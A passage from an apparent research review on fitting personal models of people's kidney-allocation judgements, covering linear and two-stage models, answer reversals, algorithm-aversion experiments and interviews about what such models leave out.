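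The ellipses show that a model can predict well without matching the process behind what it predicts. The experimenters set each value by multiplying the features in pairs and adding the products. No weighted sum of the features can reproduce this exactly, but one with equal weights still reached 0.97. In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman had called linear models of judges "paramorphic", meaning that they simulate a person's judgements without copying the thinking that produced them.

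### When no outcome can show who was right

Goldberg proposed his method for decisions without recorded outcomes. One of his examples is a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates the risk to each caller and seldom learns what happened next. Since models beat experts on tasks with records, Goldberg thought it reasonable to expect the same on tasks without them. The inference is plausible for the suicide centre, because each caller either will or will not attempt suicide, and random variation in the ratings can only make them less accurate.

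Kidney allocation has no such fact to discover. Consistency still has some value, since a patient who was passed over because the judge was tired has a fair complaint. But consistency is not evidence here that the judgements are right, because a model of Ruth would also apply any prejudice she has consistently.

Equal weights also lose their main justification, because no outcome can show that they work. Dawes describes their use in a 1974 dispute over values in Denver, where the police wanted a new type of bullet. Policymakers could not agree how to weigh the bullet's ability to stop an armed suspect, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The researchers advising them suggested weighting all three equally, and the city council and the other parties accepted the bullet chosen this way.

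However, the experts' ratings for injury and for risk to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. Counting them separately gave roughly two-thirds of the weight to avoiding harm and one-third to stopping power, so even "equal" weights depended on how someone had divided up the features. The chosen bullet was also better than the old one on all three considerations, which must have made agreement easier than when two patients need the same kidney and no choice is better for both.

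### Editing the features before weighing them

Dawes knew of one published study in which models of judges did not outperform the judges themselves. In this 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and linear models of their judgments classified 72% correctly. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, whose distributions were highly skewed, and refitted the models. After this change, 72% of the models predicted better than the officers they were based on, so the earlier result was due to how the ratios had been scaled.

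A model presented by Cousins and colleagues at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, learns this step from each person's choices. First, it applies an editing rule to each feature, as Lena did when she ignored the number of dependents. Other rules might ignore criminal record or give less credit for each additional year of life. A comparison rule then combines the edited features to choose a patient. It may add up points, count how many features favour each patient (tallying), or use only the most important feature on which the patients differ.

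Cousins and colleagues derive their formula from axioms about how often a person would choose one option over another. They assume that the order of presentation does not matter, so someone who chooses A over B 70% of the time chooses B over A 30% of the time. They also assume that the probabilities for A against B and for B against C determine the probability for A against C. A more technical axiom is that, for any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is a possible rival over whom the patient would be chosen with that probability.

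The remaining axiom concerns features. If we know how a longer wait would change the person's choices, and how an extra dependent would change them, we must be able to work out the effect of both changes together. From these axioms, Cousins and colleagues prove that the person's choices must follow the formula

P(x over y) = σ([h₁(x₁) − h₁(y₁)] + [h₂(x₂) − h₂(y₂)] + …)

Here x₁ and y₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, h₁ is the editing rule for that feature, and σ is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic function. If every editing rule is a straight line and σ is logistic, this is the ordinary linear Bradley-Terry model. The axiom about three options now means that leads add up, so if A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, A leads C by two.

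Some people's priorities depend on context. They might consider life-years only when a patient has no dependents. A weaker version of the axiom about features allows this by letting one feature, c, determine which editing rules apply to the others:

P(x over y) = σ([h₁(x₁, given x's c) − h₁(y₁, given y's c)] + …)

When c represents dependents, the model learns one life-years curve for patients without dependents and another for patients with them. It then scores each patient using the curve for their group.

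Cousins and colleagues describe their axioms as weaker than the classical ones, and none of them requires linear weights. But the axioms about order, three-way comparisons and possible rivals together force every patient to have a single score, so a person's preferences can never go round in a circle. Tallying can produce exactly that:

| | Life-years gained | Years waiting | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
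| Patient D | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| Patient E | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Patient F | 10 | 6 | 1 |

D beats E on life-years and waiting, E beats F on life-years and dependents, and F beats D on waiting and dependents. No set of scores can match all three choices. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that real people sometimes violate such axioms, and say that theirs describe how people would ideally like to decide. A model built on them may therefore remove inconsistencies from a person's reasoning as well as record it.

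### A judge whose rule is known

Researchers can most easily check whether a model has found someone's rule when they wrote the rule themselves. Cousins and colleagues simulated five judges, one of which gives a point to the patient who would gain more life-years, a point to each patient with any dependents, and a point to each patient who has waited more than six years. The program then adds random noise from a standard normal distribution to the difference in points and chooses the patient favoured by the result.

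| | Patient A | Points | Patient B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained | 10 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Dependents | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Years waiting | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | | 1 |

The original two patients tie, so the judge chooses each of them half the time. If patient A had waited seven years, A would lead by two points to one, and the judge would choose A 84% of the time. Giving A three more dependents would change nothing.

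The researchers generated 1,000 choices by this judge and fitted several models to 70% of them. On the other 30%, the two-stage model predicted 76% of choices correctly, compared with 74% for a linear logistic model and 68% for a decision tree. Noise limits the accuracy of any model, since no model can predict a tie better than a coin toss or predict the choice correctly more than 84% of the time when one option leads by one point. The learned editing rules are more revealing than the small difference in accuracy, because they showed a jump between no dependents and one, and another after six years of waiting, as in the judge's actual rule.

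The point for life-years does not fit the formula, though, because it depends on both patients. If three patients differ only in that they would gain 5, 10 and 20 years, the judge gives the patient with more years a one-point lead in every pair. In the additive formula, however, the lead of 20 over 5 must equal the lead of 20 over 10 plus the lead of 10 over 5, which is two points. The two-stage model can therefore only approximate this part of the rule, and its overall accuracy does not reveal the problem.

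### Fifty-five people whose rules are unknown

For real judgements, Cousins and colleagues used the choices that Boerstler's team had collected about kidney patients. After they removed repeated cases, there were an average of 383 answers per person in one study of 15 participants and 330 per person in another of 40. They fitted a separate model to 70% of each person's answers, tested it on the remaining 30%, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The last column of the table averages the results for the five simulated judges.

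| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Linear (logistic) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Additive, with smooth curves | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

These results support the use of readable personal models, since neither the neural network nor any other black box tested did better than the two simplest of the leading models. They are weaker evidence that the two-stage model captures how people think. In the first study it did no better than the linear model, and in the second it correctly predicted about one more of the 99 answers held back for each person. Its advantage was four percentage points on the simulated judges, which did use shortcuts such as thresholds. Either real people rely less on such shortcuts, or the surveys gave them too few chances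 to show that they use them.

Participant P4's results show what the extra stage can add. In the two-stage model, dependents and alcohol consumption mattered most to P4, and criminal record hardly mattered. Going from no dependents to one made far more difference than going from one to two, and life expectancy counted only for patients without dependents. The linear model identified which features mattered but did not capture the threshold at one dependent or the way having dependents changed the effect of life expectancy. It predicted 76% of P4's choices, compared with 78% for the two-stage model.

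The decision tree found the threshold and the effect of context but predicted only 70% of P4's choices, the lowest accuracy of the three models. If the two-stage account of P4 is right, the tree still revealed more about P4's reasoning than the linear model did, so accuracy is a poor guide to which model best describes how a person decides.

The account is unconfirmed because the researchers did not ask P4 about it. Patients in P4's study had at most two dependents, so P4's answers can hardly distinguish a threshold from credit that declines steeply with each additional dependent. It would help to have P4 choose between a patient with one dependent and a patient with six, and to show P4 both rules and ask which is closer to how P4 decides. Cousins and colleagues took their shortcuts from what people said in earlier interviews, so a threshold is plausible for someone, though not necessarily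 for P4. They did not test whether users understand and trust the models, and leave that to future work.

The fitted model also cannot capture a preference for the middle of a scale. The researchers required every editing rule to run in one direction, so more of a feature either always helps a patient or always counts against them. The obesity scale in the second study started at "underweight", so a person could favour patients of normal weight over both underweight and obese patients. The model would represent that preference as simpler than it is.

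### How often people reverse themselves

A person's inconsistency limits how accurately a model can predict their choices. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions, with six pairs repeated throughout. In the second study, three of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer, and participants gave their usual answer to these more than 99% of the time. On the three contested pairs, they departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

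Carelessness does not seem to explain this. After each choice, the software asked participants to confirm it, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. Reversals also took longer than usual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds for the original A and B pair, compared with 9.1. The number of differences between patients was not the cause either, since the patients in one of the obvious pairs differed on all five features.

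The most likely explanation for the reversals is that the choices were close. Participants reversed more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. The method itself produces part of this link, because the researchers fitted the weights to data that included the repeated pairs, and someone who wavers over a pair will tend to get similar scores for it. The longer response times independently support the explanation. Boerstler and colleagues point out that people's answers are least reliable in hard cases, which reveal the most about where a person draws the line.

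The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs. For an artificial judge that followed one fixed rule perfectly, the figure was 89%, so about half the disagreement could come from fitting each model to so few answers. Models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs, but the researchers fitted those models to all of each person's sessions, which made them less noisy. The gap between 80% and 73% therefore probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

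Reversals also limit how accurately any model can predict participants' choices. Across all six repeated pairs in the second study, participants gave their usual answer 93% of the time. If the rest of the survey had a similar mix of easy and hard pairs, which it may not, even a perfect model of everyone's usual answers would score only about 93%. The linear model already scored 89%, so a more faithful model of how people decide could predict only slightly better.

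### Reproducing, averaging or questioning a reversal

Suppose Lena chooses patient A over patient B 86% of the time. A system could reproduce her inconsistency by choosing B 14% of the time. If she is indifferent between the two patients, choosing at random may reflect her view well. Boerstler and colleagues note, however, that the patients are not indifferent. A hospital that wants a lottery for close cases can hold one openly, with equal chances, instead of letting the odds depend on how often Lena wavers.

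A model in Goldberg's tradition would instead treat reversals as noise and always give Lena's usual answer. This would match her next answer 86% of the time, whereas a single earlier answer of her own would match it only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). A model can thus predict Lena's next answer better than one of her own earlier answers does, provided that her reversals come from something like tiredness and not from a change of mind.

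The timing of reversals helps to distinguish wavering from a change of mind. Keswani and colleagues' study of 404 people repeated six cases twice within every session as well as across sessions. Someone who gives both answers in one session is more likely to be wavering than to have changed their principles, but a person may well have changed their mind if they give one answer throughout the first week and the other throughout the second.

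When a person changes an answer, a system can also show them both answers and ask which one they stand by, or why the two differ. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating questions whenever the stakes are high, and argue that policies on such matters should not depend on studies that never test for changed answers. If Lena's lapses are independent, a single answer differs from her usual choice 14% of the time, and the majority of three answers differs from it 5% of the time. But repetition can't help someone whose answers split evenly, because that person has no usual answer. In that case, only the person's reasons, or an option to say "I can't decide", could show what the model should do.

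Asking people the same questions again demands a lot of them. Of the 82 people recruited for the second study, only 29 answered all 600 questions, even though they were paid volunteers on a survey website. A practical system would have to save its follow-up questions for contested cases, where they matter most because one person's reversal could change who gets the kidney. For the obvious pairs, a single answer is nearly always enough.

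### A language model as a stand-in

A large language model could replace the fitted rule. A developer would give it a person's earlier answers, or their views in their own words, and ask how that person would decide a new case. The model could use facts that no survey listed, such as a patient's only dependent being about to leave home. Cousins and colleagues did not include a language model in their comparison, so their results do not show whether one would predict people's decisions better than a linear rule.

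A fair test would compare the language model with both that linear rule and the person's own consistency. Matching 86% of Lena's answers would be as much as anyone could expect on contested cases, but a poor score on obvious ones. Hoffman's distinction would still apply even if the score were high. A language model can explain a choice in sentences Lena might have written, but unless she recognises the reasons as hers, they are no better evidence of how she decides than a list of weights. If she objects, she cannot simply correct a weight on dependents. She could add an instruction, but she would have to test new cases to learn what it had changed.

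## Experiments with users: understanding, correcting and adjusting a model

If Lena's personal model is a list of weights, she can correct the weight on dependents, but only if she notices it is wrong. A committee also has to be willing to use a rule, or its members will go back to deciding each case by hand. To study both problems, researchers give people a task, randomly vary what they see of a model or how far they may change its output, and compare what they do.

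### Seeing the weights and missing the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team asked people to estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Their first experiment had 1,250 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Four groups saw predictions from a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with or without the model's weights. The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so these groups differed only in what they saw of the model. A fifth group had no model.

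After ten practice apartments, participants judged 12 new ones. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the simpler model's two weights were best at guessing its predictions. Judging by the reported statistics, they led the other groups by roughly 0.9 standard deviations (the typical spread between participants), which is a large effect. But they followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-feature black box. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had planned the experiment to detect gaps of $50,000 or more, so they could have missed a smaller difference. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate on average than the people using it.

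The last two apartments were unusual. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers invented, had three. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it priced both apartments too high. People with a model overestimated these prices compared with people who had none. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's weights, including the one that caused the mistake, stayed closer to its mistaken price than people who could not. The gap was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high.

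People may find a prediction more convincing when they understand where it comes from, or the weights may distract them from the strange layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues favour the second explanation, information overload. In their third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced every apartment before learning that there would be a model. Those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments. The note might also have worked by making people distrust the model, so the experiment does not fully separate the two explanations.

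The third experiment also measured the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first guess towards the model's prediction. Someone who guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has moved half the distance, a weight of 0.5. This measure, too, showed no meaningful difference between the simple visible model and the eight-feature black box.

A kidney committee could make the same mistake. Under Lena's rule each dependent adds 1.5 points, so a patient with eight dependents gets 12 points for that alone, which outweighs almost anything else in the file. A member could know the weight and still approve the result without noticing why the patient came first. The experiments suggest two easy precautions. Members could rank the patients before they see any scores, and the software could flag unusual values.

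Incorrect advice also affected judgements about people in two experiments reported by Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system, which they received either before or after giving their own judgement.

### A small power to adjust

People often stop using a model once they have seen it make mistakes, even when it makes smaller mistakes than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. Their 2016 paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its output.

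Participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American high-school students on a national maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn a bonus for accuracy. All of them learned that a statistical model was available and that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, they chose between the model's predictions and their own. Some had to accept every prediction unchanged if they chose the model, while others could adjust each one by a few percentiles.

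The table includes a later replication, *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021), in which German students predicted share prices. Participant numbers are totals across all conditions in each experiment.

| Experiment | Participants | Chose a fixed model | Chose an adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, in a laboratory | 288 | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles) |
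| Dietvorst and colleagues, online | 816 | 47% | 71% (by up to 10), 68% (by up to 2) |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, follow-up | 2,014 | 46% | 69% (by up to 5) |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | 157 | 44% | 69% (by up to €5 on a price of about €100) |

Cutting the limit on how far people could change the model's predictions from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to how many chose the model. On average, people changed predictions by only 5 percentiles when the limit was 10, and by 1.3 when it was 2.

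The effect also occurred with human predictions. In the follow-up, some participants were offered another person's predictions instead of a model's. Being allowed to adjust them raised uptake from 21% to 41%, about the same increase as for the model. People seem to dislike committing to any outside source they cannot overrule.

If so, showing people how a model works may not be enough to make them use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 online participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, with an additive model whose average error was 80 bikes. Some could adjust the model's predictions and others could not, and some in each group saw the model's curves. As before, letting people adjust the predictions made them more likely to choose the model. Seeing the curves had a smaller effect that was not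 statistically significant. However, only 180 participants had to make that choice, so a difference of less than about 15 percentage points would probably have missed significance, and the curves may still help a little.

Researchers have had less success replicating the aversion that adjustment is meant to overcome. Prahl and Van Swol, in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, did not find that people generally use human advice more than automated advice. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave 292 people in Switzerland the student task and let them choose between predictions from the model and from another person, telling them that the two were equally accurate. Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its predictions, and 73% when they could adjust them. These results don't contradict Dietvorst's, because his participants chose between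 a model's predictions and their own. People may trust a model more than they trust a stranger, but less than they trust themselves.

### Adjusting the settings instead of the answer

A committee that edits a weight changes every later case, whereas changing a prediction affects only one. Gubaydullina and colleagues tested something closer to editing a weight. The share price in their experiment depended on four factors, and one group could choose, once, how strongly the forecasting program took account of market sentiment, one of the four. In this group 58% chose the program, compared with 44% when people had no control and 69% when they could adjust the answers.

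The data are too thin to support the researchers' conclusion that people want the final say over results and that control over settings helps less. With about 50 people in each group, the 14-point rise from choosing a setting could reflect anything from a small drop to a rise of over 30 points, and the 11-point gap between the two kinds of control could also be due to chance. Participants also read in the instructions that sentiment had only a medium influence on the price, which gave them little reason to value control over it. More encouragingly, earlier research reviewed in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) found that letting people choose a forecasting model and its settings can make them more satisfied and less inclined to change its predictions afterwards.

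### Whether the adjustments improve the result

Dietvorst's third study, with 818 people, separated the effect of adjusting from the effect of choosing. In the first of two rounds, random assignment determined whether each participant had to accept the model's predictions, could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles or could change them freely. People who could change them freely made significantly larger errors than the unaltered model, while the limited adjustments did not detectably reduce accuracy.

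In the second round, participants picked a method themselves.

| Method chosen | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model with free adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own predictions | 24.5 |

Because people chose their own method, some of these differences may reflect who chose each method. The ranking still shows why letting people adjust a model slightly can improve results overall, even if their adjustments don't make it more accurate. Suppose 47% of a group would use a fixed model and 70% an adjustable one, as in the online study. If the model's error is 18.2 and that of people on their own is 24.5, the group's average error falls from 21.5 to 20.1, provided the adjustments do no harm. The gain would disappear if adjustments raised the model's error to 20.3, which is about the level it reached when people could adjust it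 freely.

This benefit comes entirely from people who would otherwise have ignored the model. A hospital that can require its staff to use a rule does not get this benefit, so it must justify adjustments by how much they improve the decisions.

The evidence from Sele and Chugunova on that question is discouraging. Their participants could change predictions as much as they liked, and their changes made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to change the predictions that were furthest from the truth, and made smaller changes when they did. One possible reason is that students with surprising results often had unremarkable profiles, so the predictions looked sensible to participants, who saw only the facts that the model had used.

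The bicycle experiment gives some hope. Of its 280 participants, 68 made smaller errors than the model, and 67 of those 68 had seen its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people can find and correct a model's weaknesses. Some of the 67 may just have been lucky, since small random changes to 20 predictions will sometimes reduce the average error.

### Training a model on the decisions people make with it

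Developers usually train a model to be accurate and then look for a way to present it. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, reverse this order. Their model gives no recommendation. It learns what to show a person so that the person decides well, by minimising

average loss(correct answer, person's decision after seeing the display)

Training a neural network requires knowing how a small change in the display would change the loss, and nobody can calculate this when a human makes the decision. The researchers therefore collect some real decisions and train a second network to imitate them. They use this second network to improve the display, show the new display to people, and retrain the second network on their decisions. They repeat this until the results stop improving.

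They tried this on three tasks. In the simplest, people had to say whether a three-dimensional cloud of points formed an X or an O, which is visible only from the right angle. The starting view came from a network that classified every cloud correctly, but people could not interpret it. After five rounds of at most 20 questions each, people also classified every cloud correctly. A representation that works perfectly for a machine can thus be useless to a person, although real decisions seldom have one viewing angle that makes the answer obvious.

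The second task was to judge from a few words whether a film review was positive or negative. People were right 76% of the time with words the new method selected and 65% with words from LIME, a common tool for explaining black boxes. The black box scored 78% using the full reviews. But LIME is meant to pick the words that best account for the black box's prediction, and in this test it sometimes gave "female" as a sign of a negative review. That word doesn't help a reader understand the review, but someone checking the black box for prejudice needs to see it. A display that helps people decide can therefore hide what they need to correct the model.

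The third task used real loan applications. Participants saw five facts about each application and a computer-generated face whose expression the model controlled, then approved or refused the loan. At first the faces were arbitrary and made people less accurate than they were with the facts alone. After six rounds, accuracy reached 94% of what other participants achieved when they saw the model's predicted chance of repayment. The model alone did better than either group.

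Hilgard and colleagues give two reasons for the shortfall. The first is that they had also trained the faces to preserve similarities between applications, so that people could reason by comparing cases, which reduced accuracy somewhat. The second is that people on Mechanical Turk had nothing at stake and no reason to resist a prediction, whereas loan officers might. Accuracy fell when the researchers swapped faces between applications with the same predicted decision, so the faces must have conveyed more than "approve" or "refuse", which gives the first reason some support.

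The paper presents this kind of advice as a way to preserve people's agency, since they make every decision themselves. But if a lender replaced the correct answer in the formula with the answer most profitable to itself, the same training would produce faces that steer loan officers towards the profitable answer, while the officers still felt that they were deciding. Hilgard and colleagues acknowledge that such methods could be used for persuasion and call for scrutiny of them.

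### Influence and the feeling of influence

A person has real influence over a decision if it would have been different had they wanted something else. This is distinct from feeling influential, and several of these experiments measured that feeling as well as what people did.

In Dietvorst's third study, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process than people who could not. Those who could adjust it by at most 10 percentiles were as satisfied as those who could adjust it freely. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unaltered, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept it. Having had some control apparently made some people more willing to give it up. But Dietvorst and colleagues point out that people in the forced group had made no predictions of their own and so had received no feedback on how badly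 they might do.

Confidence is also a poor guide. Participants in the Swiss experiment rated their confidence at 48 out of 100 when they could adjust predictions and 41 when they could not, although their adjustments did harm. In the first apartment experiment, people were slightly more confident in the simple visible model than in the eight-feature black box, but they did not follow it more closely. The difference in confidence was no longer significant when the experiment was repeated.

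Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest that developers might give users only an illusion of control, which would encourage them to use a model without letting them make its predictions worse. This could improve forecasts of share prices, but it would deceive the forecasters. For a kidney rule, a committee is there to bring its members' values into the decision. An illusion of control would defeat that purpose, because it would secure the members' cooperation while leaving their values out.

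Limited adjustments can have a similar effect without any deception. Suppose a committee may raise or lower each patient's score by up to half a point, which changes the gap between two patients by at most one point. The committee could not reverse Patient B's 2.5-point lead over Patient A under Ruth's rule, but it could reverse A's 0.9-point lead under Omar's. Before adopting a limit, a hospital could count how many past cases the committee could have changed. If there are almost none, the members' satisfaction is little evidence of their power over the results.

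### What a short task leaves out

Most participants were students or online workers, who spent perhaps half an hour on the task and could lose at most a small bonus. In Dietvorst's online study the largest bonus was 50 cents. No participant had to explain a decision to a family or defend it to an employer.

Those pressures may make professionals less willing to follow a model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used algorithms to make predictions about patients. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) uses a mathematical model to suggest a possible reason. In it, a worker who wants to appear skilled overrides an algorithm even when it is more accurate than he is, and does so more often when the algorithm is less certain. A right to adjust could therefore have a different effect in a hospital than online, because a doctor might use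 it to show that she adds something.

Professionals may also know things that the model does not. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments sometimes improve predictions when the forecaster has important extra information, which their participants lacked. Sele and Chugunova expect the balance between uptake and accuracy to depend on how reliable the model is, how expert the person is and whether they can examine the information behind a recommendation. Someone who uses a rule for a year may learn where it goes wrong, or may stop checking it, and an experiment with 20 cases cannot show which.

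The advice in these experiments was a number, a few words or a picture. A language model can also generate arguments for its answer and replies to objections, which might help people find its mistakes or lead them to drop a correct doubt.

Every task also had a right answer, so the researchers could count an adjustment that moved away from it as an error. Kidney allocation has no such answer, so an experiment on it would need other measures, such as whether members make the same adjustment when they see the same case a week later, and whether they still want it after seeing which patient it moved down.

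## Interviews: what people say a model of their judgement leaves out

A committee member who moves a patient up the list leaves a record of the change but not the reason. The features on the screen also limit what people can express through their choices and adjustments. In an interview, they can object to a feature, ask for a fact that wasn't listed, or say that the question is the wrong one.

### Twenty people on an imaginary committee

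Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people online between January and July 2024. They asked each participant to imagine joining a hospital committee as a community member and proposing rules for allocating kidneys, without being bound by existing regulations. Participants first said which facts about a patient should and should not count, then thought aloud over three pairs of patients. The first pair differed only in two features that the participant had just called relevant, one favouring each patient. The other two pairs were the same for everyone, and the researchers picked them because people in Boerstler's study had often reversed their answers to them.

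The third pair repeated the choice between Patient A, with 10 years to gain and a dependent, and Patient B, with 20 years and none. Twelve of the 20 chose A. One of them, P14, pictured the dependent as a child, although the interviewers' examples of dependents also included elderly parents. P14 thought 10 years could be the difference between "leaving a child and leaving a young adult", so the value of those years depended on the dependent's age, which the survey's features did not include. A model fitted to P14's choices would therefore weight an 85-year-old father the same as a child.

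P13 also chose A, but only because A had waited longer and everything else seemed to cancel out. P13 had found the second pair harder. P13 had said earlier that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not count, but then hesitated over them as a sign of the patient's quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Four participants changed their view of a feature in this way while explaining their choices. Two of them changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons, so asking people to explain a preference can change it.

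Some participants' rules came partly from the briefing. The interviewers had told all participants that patients live 5–10 years on dialysis on average, and four participants counted waiting time only once it reached that range. Without that figure, they might have valued every year of waiting equally.

One clear explanation is enough to establish that a consideration exists. P14's answer shows that a survey without dependents' ages can miss something that matters to at least one person. But 20 interviews cannot show how common a consideration is. Ten of the participants used thresholds or similar adjustments to a feature, which even in a random sample would be compatible with anything from 27% to 73% of the public doing the same. These participants were paid volunteers from a survey website, 13 of them women, and they leaned liberal on average.

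### Features people refused

Almost every participant ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation without prompting. Most also refused to count working hours, because the hours seemed medically irrelevant or because counting them would make getting a kidney depend on productivity. Participants disagreed about criminal records. Some would count serious violent crimes, while others thought it unfair to hold the past against a patient, and three worried about making existing social biases worse.

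A linear rule gives a weight of zero to any feature these people refused to use, which loses part of what they meant. Suppose employers tend to reject people with criminal records, so that a rule counting working hours also favours patients without a record. Someone who refused to use criminal records because of bias would want working hours removed from the rule as well, while someone who merely finds the records uninteresting would not mind.

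As with waiting time, people counted drinking and smoking for different reasons. Some used them to predict whether the patient would look after the new kidney, and others saw them as grounds for blame. Both groups would mark down a heavy drinker, but they might disagree about a patient who stopped drinking ten years ago, who would probably look after the kidney but might still be blamed for the past drinking.

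Three participants hoped an AI would be more objective than they were. They suspected themselves of bias, such as favouring patients with dependents because of their own experience as parents. A model fitted to their choices would learn any such bias.

### The same patient by different routes

In the second pair, Patient G would gain about five more years of life than Patient H, had one more dependent and was of normal weight. H had waited two years longer and could work more hours. Fourteen participants chose G. One of them gave G three points and H two, and said that dependents and life-years mattered more than the rest. P18 reached the same answer by discarding features. Two years of waiting seemed a small difference to P18, who also would not weigh the suffering of one child who loses a parent against that of two, and so chose based on life-years.

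A linear rule could match both people's answers. But suppose G and H would gain the same number of years. The points would tie at two each, and the extra weight on dependents would favour G. P18 would have little besides the wait on which to base a decision, and might choose H.

People have a practical reason to distrust a model that reaches their answers by different reasoning. One participant said of AI in general, "They don't have my thought process", and worried that they might rank priorities differently. Keswani and colleagues argue that a model must handle the relevant factors as people do to earn their trust. They also cite earlier research in which people expected an AI to justify moral decisions as fully as a human would.

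The interviews give this argument only weak support, because no participant saw a model of their own judgement. Seventeen of the 20 wanted AI used cautiously, with substantial human oversight, but their concerns also included errors, bias against marginalised groups and a lack of empathy. One participant even welcomed a computer that would do "the cold math", as long as its criteria were fair, because they could follow its answer without guilt.

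The argument also depends on people accurately describing how they decide. When the interviewers offered five descriptions of how people decide, most participants said that giving each feature a weight came closest to their own method. They could rank the features by importance but could not give precise weights, and many confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

Another participant, P17, reported giving waiting time more weight in the third pair because the patients were closer on other features. This suggests a weight that changes from case to case, which a linear rule cannot have, but a fixed weight could produce the same choices because waiting time decides the total whenever the other differences are small. A researcher would have to change one feature at a time over many pairs to tell which explanation is right, and each participant judged only three.

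### Options missing from the form

One participant was uneasy about ranking patients by age because everyone should be "treated and kept alive". Someone asked to choose between two patients cannot give that answer. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, generalise this kind of complaint into an objection to building rules from preferences. Their example is the system San Francisco introduced in 2011 to assign children to public schools.

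Families ranked as many schools as they liked, with 72 to choose from at elementary level. An algorithm then assigned places to satisfy the rankings as far as capacity allowed. Some children had priority at over-subscribed schools, and a lottery broke ties. The system disappointed so many people that the school board voted in 2018 to redesign it. Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and analysed the district's policy documents to find out why people were disappointed.

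Part of their answer is that the form left out what some families most wanted. The city's African American Parent Advisory Council asked for good programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their communities for them. Families cannot make that request by ranking existing schools. If a family without a car ranks the struggling school nearby first, it can get its first choice and still not get a good school.

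Satisfying people's preferences can also reproduce an existing injustice. White, better-off parents acknowledged that their peers strongly preferred a few schools reputed to be the best, which often had more white, better-off pupils. Robertson and Salehi report that the schools would remain heavily segregated even if every child got their first choice. The district gave priority to children from areas with the lowest-performing schools, and most of those eligible got their first choice, but many still enrolled in under-served schools. An algorithm could therefore satisfy every preference and still fail to provide the diverse classrooms and equal access that the district wanted.

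The school case differs from the kidney case because parents were competing for places for their own children, whereas the kidney participants had nothing to gain from their answers. Injustice could still enter a kidney rule through features such as criminal records, as three of those participants feared. Ignoring parents' preferences would not necessarily be fairer, because the usual method, assigning children by address, reproduces housing segregation in schools. Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can build trust where people have roughly equal power and resources.

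### Ways to widen the question

One reply is to let participants choose the features. Robertson and Salehi suggest that families could weight factors such as distance and language programmes, or say which children should have priority. This could show the district what is missing, for example if most families in a neighbourhood want a language programme close to home and no nearby school has one. Until the district adds one, the algorithm can assign only existing places.

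Someone also has to draw up the list of factors, and a factor such as average test scores might bring back parents' assumptions about race and income. When people edit the list matters too, because P13 would have removed working hours at the start and wanted them back two pairs later.

Developers seldom give people even this much influence. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 papers on AI projects that used participatory methods. All 80 projects involved people in designing the user interface, but only eight gave them a say in the type of model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds.

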